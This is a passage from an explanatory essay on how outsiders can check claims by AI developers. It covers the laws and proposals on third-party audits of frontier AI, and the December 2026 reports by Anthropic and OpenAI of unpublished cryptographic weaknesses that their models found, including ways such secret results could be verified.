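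Auditors also need the right kind of access, which more access does not always provide. To check how fast Anthropic's research was going, METR needed test scores and interviews far more than a copy of the weights. This kind of audit exposes business secrets but creates little risk of model theft.

### Binding duties in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is binding. According to Hurel and colleagues, it requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them for dangerous capabilities, try to break their safeguards and assess the risks. The Act allows a company to do this testing itself.

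The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on outside evaluation. Signing is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to a model's inner workings and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what "sufficient" means. A company could cite the code to justify offering two weeks of prompting, while an evaluator could cite it to request six months of access to the weights.

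California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none can comply by reporting that. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on January 1, 2027, takes much the same approach. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes both as transparency bills. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing rules generally require companies to have some kind of safety policy but may not require it to meet any particular standard.

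None of these laws requires a developer to let an outside auditor examine the whole company, even at AAL-1. The laws may still help auditors, because a published safety policy contains claims they can check.

### Promises and proposals

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on November 9, 2026, is a voluntary declaration by governments and companies. The developers that signed it promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in keeping with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already allows a short outside test could argue that it has nothing to change. In a more general passage, the signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards recognised by national authorities, with independent evaluation, but this commitment has little effect where the authorities have not recognised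 any standards.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the Paris declaration on AI safety and security sets no shared limits on risk and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Official lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, including the United Kingdom and Japan, but only nine companies. The Canadian page says the declaration was open to new signatures, which would explain the extra countries but not why the Dutch list omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

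Some governments have asked for more than they obtained in Paris. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for mandatory testing of AI models by qualified third parties, The Decoder reports. The tests would cover risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model, much as the US aviation regulator can ground unsafe aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) adds that Amodei wanted these requirements to go beyond President Trump's executive order on AI. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published the same month, proposed requiring developers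 to use external evaluators and disclose the results.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would place evaluators inside AI labs and let the government stop risky training. The essay treats these proposals separately from Anthropic's voluntary steps. The company had already given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but no law requires it or its competitors to do so.

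| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Developers must test the riskiest models but may do it themselves |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | Signatories promise evaluators "sufficient access" |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 |
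| Paris Call | Voluntary promise | Developers will support it "where appropriate" |
| Call by 21 countries' leaders and the European Commission | Proposal | Mandatory testing |
| Amodei's legislation | Proposal | Mandatory testing, with evaluators inside labs |

### Too few auditors and no settled standards

If a government made audits compulsory now, there would not be enough people to do them well. The Frontier Model Forum writes that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Rules on independence make the shortage worse, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit but let other experts with conflicts work on specific technical tasks, provided they disclose any shares. They also want to train academics as auditors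 and let several organisations share an audit under one lead. Because these measures would take time, there is an argument for starting with the few leading companies.

The lack of standards is harder to fix. The Forum says assessors design their studies so differently that their results are hard to compare. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no generally accepted, detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. They propose fixing the goals of an audit and letting the methods change with the technology. An independent body would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation, as an American board already does for the auditors of listed companies. That might keep auditors honest and competent, but it wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. For now, auditors can do verification much better than evaluation.

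### False assurance

A weak audit can do more harm than no audit if it makes customers and regulators less careful. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals after auditors approved their books. They also note that the public tends to think an audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less.

Their main remedy is to print the assurance level and its assumptions in every report. They also want a favourable finding to lapse when the company makes an important change, because a new tool or filter can make the finding misleading within days. An EU security certificate for a chip, by comparison, can last five years. Both measures will help careful readers, but others may notice only that a company passed.

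Financial dependence on clients is another source of false assurance. Auditors in other fields try not to earn more than about 10 or 15% of their fees from any one client. An auditor that worked only for AI developers of equal size would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven willing to pay. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client. They would prefer that developers not pay their auditors directly, but they require this only from AAL-3 upwards. The experiment in Gujarat is a reason to end direct payment at the lower levels too, where auditors already rely more on what the company tells them.

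### Small firms and large ones

At the upper estimate of $600,000, an AAL-1 audit would cost 0.12% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 12% for one that earns $5 million, so a fixed cost like this could keep new competitors out. SB 53 avoids much of this problem by reserving its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But size is a poor guide to danger, and Brundage and colleagues instead define frontier AI by what a model can do, which would include a small company with a very capable model. A government could pay for small companies' audits, or start by requiring audits only of companies that sell to it, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as an early step.

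Large companies could also shape the rules to suit themselves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, because a law requiring roughly what Anthropic already does would add little to its costs and might add a lot to its rivals'. But Amodei's proposals would also let a government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which suggests that commercial advantage is not the only motive.

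Brundage and colleagues propose giving people from outside the AI and auditing industries a significant share of the seats on the body that oversees auditors, funding it from several sources, and having more than one government appoint its board. They warn against shielding AI companies from lawsuits in return for shallow audits, which would leave almost everyone else worse off. These measures don't guarantee good rules, because an oversight board will still need technical advice, and many of the people best able to give it work for AI companies.

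## Cryptographic weaknesses announced but not published

Cryptographers have long tested encryption systems without relying on an auditor. The designers publish everything about a system except the users' secret keys, and other people try to break it. If enough capable people fail for enough years, users begin to trust the system. A secret design could be just as strong, but hardly anyone would have tested it.

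Each failed attempt adds only a little trust, but a successful one can settle the question immediately, because a secret key is easy to check even if it is very hard to find.

SIKE is a good example. In 2022 it was still a candidate in NIST's contest to standardize *post-quantum cryptography*, meaning methods designed to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most internet traffic, but nobody has built one. SIDH, the scheme behind SIKE, had been public since 2011. At the end of July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* along with a program that carried out the attack. On a single processor core, the program recovered a key for the smallest proposed version of SIKE in about an hour. It also solved two puzzles that Microsoft had set, one with a $50,000 prize,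 in a few minutes each.

A sceptic could test Castryck and Decru's claim without trusting them, by creating a new SIKE key, giving their program the public half and seeing whether it returned the secret half. The program needed commercial algebra software, but other researchers soon rewrote it for a free package. SIKE's designers accepted the result and told people not to use the system.

SIKE also shows that trust based on failed attacks can be misplaced. The attack that broke it used a theorem from 1997 that few cryptographers knew, so reviewers all overlooked the same weakness for eleven years, much as the evaluators of Infineon's chips all overlooked a flaw in those.

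### The announcements of December 2026

In late November 2026, rumours spread that AI companies had made a breakthrough against encryption. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, pointed out on November 29 that no company had announced one. The next day, Anthropic published papers about lattices, the mathematics behind several of the new post-quantum standards. Many people connected the papers with the rumours, but the two turned out to be unrelated.

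On December 2, the US government issued two statements that differed in tone. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects America's classified networks, told the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weakened some cryptography in use (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It said these discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. But in a joint statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office, the NSA said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

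The two statements are compatible. Classified networks hold information that may have to stay secret for decades, and spies can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. The calmer statement was for everyone else, and it ruled out only a threat that was both "immediate and widespread". The threat could still be immediate for a few targets, or become widespread in a few years.

That night eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Apple and Google, backed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

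On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists about a new encryption threat, saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said the discovery concerned algorithms in current use but would not name them or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

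On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" in recent months, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect the post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose. They did not name any algorithm, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

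### What an outsider can infer

If two rival companies independently found the same weakness, each has replicated the other's result, which would be strong evidence that the weakness is real. But it is unclear from the statement whether they found the same one. If they found different weaknesses, neither discovery confirms the other, though two discoveries in a few months would suggest that there are more to find.

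Outsiders also can't check the claim that the two companies reached their results separately. A rumour that a system has a flaw is a useful hint about where to look, and without dates nobody can tell whether one company had heard about the other's work. Each company could have published a hash commitment to its result as soon as it had one, which would now help to settle the question.

Government experts are the best check so far on claims of unpublished weaknesses. The NSA employs many mathematicians who could test such a claim, and it would have looked foolish if it had warned the country and the claim was wrong. It also breaks foreign encryption, and it gives up some of that ability by urging everyone to replace a weak system. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning "quite rare".

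But the government had other reasons to press for the change. President Trump had signed an order in June to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography, and Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that one of the NSA's own deadlines fell on January 1. The NSA might have urged its operators to hurry without any discovery, so its explicit statement that companies had disclosed one is better evidence of a discovery than the urging is.

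Britain's confirmation is weaker evidence than a second government's word would usually be. Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and referred to the NSA any questions about who had made it. The NCSC's own experts may have checked the mathematics, but Whitehouse did not say they had. The prime minister's office said only that Britain agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

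| Who spoke | What they confirmed | Where their information came from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Each found weaknesses | Their own research |
| NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office | Companies disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in use | The companies, perhaps with checks of their own |
| NCSC | The discovery is new and valid | The NSA, perhaps with checks of its own |
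| The eight technology companies | Nothing about the discovery, only support for the guidance | – |

The reassurance has the same problem. The US agencies wrote that they had reached their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies", so when the companies then said there was no immediate threat, they were partly repeating a judgement they had helped to make.

NIST (2026) does not provide further confirmation of the secret findings. It wrote on December 3 that it had assessed "the recent research results reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the quoted phrase appears to refer to the published lattice papers, not the secret findings.

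The companies' hurry is another kind of evidence, because it costs them money. They say they have moved up their switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. This suggests that they take the weaknesses seriously or expect AI to find worse ones, but it doesn't show that they are right. The timing also fits what they say about severity, since a company that thought criminals could read its traffic today would be unlikely to wait until spring. Outsiders will be able to check part of the promise, because anyone who connects to a web server can see which encryption methods it accepts.

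At least one real weakness very likely exists, because otherwise the two companies would have had to fool the NSA or conspire with it. The evidence about how serious it is comes almost entirely from one conversation between the companies and one government.

### Which systems, and how badly

In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, some of them common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the guidance included no claim that anyone had broken or weakened these methods, and that none had been approved for classified networks anyway. The guidance may only repeat an old rule.

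Experts still tried to work out what had been found. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that RSA might do as a stopgap. He also thought the attack needed no quantum computer, because the NSA had mentioned no progress in building one. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, said a reliable source had told him that P-256, one of those curves, was broken. The source may have had inside knowledge or may have been repeating a guess like Valsorda's. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and says the company was briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. According to the cryptocurrency news site Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, though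 Prince's advice could still be a sensible precaution.

Even if Schneier's source is right, "broken" could mean many different things. Cryptographers often call a system broken once somebody finds an attack faster than its designers intended, even if the attack is still very slow. P-256 was designed so that an attack would need about 2^128 steps. The table shows how long some hypothetical attacks would take on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second.

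| Steps needed | Time |
|---|---|
| 2^128, the design goal | 11 trillion years |
| 2^100 | 40,000 years |
| 2^80 | Two weeks |

Both of the last two rows would count as a break, but only one of them would worry a bank.

Real attacks vary widely in how practical they are. One attack broke SIKE in an hour on a single processor core. Anthropic's published lattice attack would need far more than 2^1000 steps on a quantum computer to break even the weakest versions of the new standards, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), made up of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, reported in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG concluded that the attack matters mainly for what it may lead to, and recommended continuing the move to the new standards. Whitehouse said the secret discovery was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research,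 which may mean that it is more practical or only that it is different.

The companies say the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards because those standards rely on different mathematics. That is a good reason to think these particular weaknesses don't carry over, but the companies don't say how much effort they put into using their models to attack the new standards. CIRG asked AI companies to share what they had attacked, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Without that information, the public can't count the companies' work as another failed attempt to break the new standards.

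Prince called the matter "a big deal", but Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the advisories and described the move as a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. On December 3, before the companies' statement, Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported experts' view that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. This view could only refer to public evidence. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no collapse was imminent.

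Bloomingbit reported a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves. Within hours of the government's warning, four wallets that had been inactive since bitcoin's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer, safer kinds of address, according to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes. These events show that a vague warning can cost people money before anyone can judge it, but they reveal little about the weakness itself, because most traders knew no more than anyone else.

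### Showing that a secret result is real

The simplest demonstration would be to solve a puzzle set by someone else, as Castryck and Decru did with Microsoft's. Independent cryptographers would publish a new public key, and the company would return the matching private key. Anyone could check the answer without learning the method. For some systems, the cryptographers could derive the public key from a newspaper headline without anyone learning the private key, so nobody could leak it.

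This works well for a practical attack. If the attack would take 40,000 years, the company could only solve a smaller puzzle, and the cryptographers would have to choose one still too large for older methods running on all of the company's computers. A solution would also reveal which system is weak, and the puzzle's size would give a rough idea of how weak. If the company declined to try, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had no attack or was being careful.

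A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing why. Shafi Goldwasser, whom the companies quote in their statement, helped invent the idea in the 1980s. A common illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind checker who thinks they are identical. The checker hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Someone who sees the colours can always say whether the checker swapped them. Someone guessing would be right 20 times in a row with a probability of (1/2)^20, about one in a million. The checker becomes convinced that the balls differ without learning which one is red.

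Researchers can now prove facts about a run of a computer program without revealing the program. A company could prove that it has a program that recovers a certain secret key within a certain number of steps. The limit on steps would show that the company had not simply used an enormous amount of computing power. If the attack is too slow to run, the company could instead prove that it holds a computer-checked proof that the attack would work. But many attacks depend partly on unproven assumptions, so no such proof exists for them.

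The company would still have to say exactly what it was proving, which means naming the system. Producing the zero-knowledge proof can also take far more computing than running the program. Some zero-knowledge proofs rely on elliptic curves. If those were the weak system, someone who could break them might be able to forge the proof, so the company would need a proof built on other mathematics.

Neither a puzzle nor a zero-knowledge proof would show that an AI model made the discovery, or that the two companies worked separately. A panel of cryptographers sworn to secrecy could investigate both claims by reading the companies' records. Without naming the weakness, the panel could also say how urgently hospitals or banks should act. The public would have to trust the panel, as it had to trust METR about the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

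CIRG is an obvious source of members. Anthropic gave several CIRG cryptographers the lattice results two weeks before publication, and they played down the practical danger without dismissing the mathematics. But CIRG's assessment covers only those papers, not the secret findings. Its independence can also be questioned, because an Anthropic employee, Steve Weis, announced the group. Weis said that it was not an Anthropic group, and CIRG states that its members serve in a personal capacity. Otto noted that CIRG's website did not explain how the group chooses what to review or how it would publish its findings.

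Some outsiders seem to know more already, but Soghoian believes they are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. The public learns nothing from this arrangement, because experts must stay quiet whether they are alarmed or think the danger is exaggerated. A useful panel would agree on its questions in advance and publish its answers whatever they were. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. He wants NIST, rather than the NSA, to speak for the government because many cryptographers distrust the NSA.

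### The case for secrecy

Secrecy is easier to defend here than it was for Anthropic's espionage report, where the company could have published more without helping attackers. Programmers can often repair a software flaw in days, but when the mathematics of a cryptographic system is weak, everyone who uses the system has to replace it, and traffic that spies have already recorded stays exposed even after they do. Even naming the system could help attackers, who could then use their own models to look for the weakness.

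But defenders need the same information to know which of their systems to replace first. Soghoian fears a Y2K-style upgrade without the years of planning and testing, in which hasty changes take down important systems. Rumours have already pointed attackers towards elliptic curves, but a hospital's IT staff would be reckless to rely on those rumours.

Secrecy also makes replication harder. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography, so an outside cryptographer may be unable to repeat the search with a public model. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on December 6 that the NSA had already shut down the companies' own AI research on cryptography. The NSA has also proposed rules for any future work that would require security clearances and let the agency see the findings first. If those rules take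 effect, the NSA will have approved most of the people who can check the next discovery.

The companies do not expect the secret to last. They write that "American labs are not the only research labs", and cite Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AISI found open models to be only months behind in hacking. If the same is true in mathematics, the secret may last less than a year. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own migration by mid-2027. Trump's order gave federal agencies until 2035, but NIST is preparing a faster timetable.
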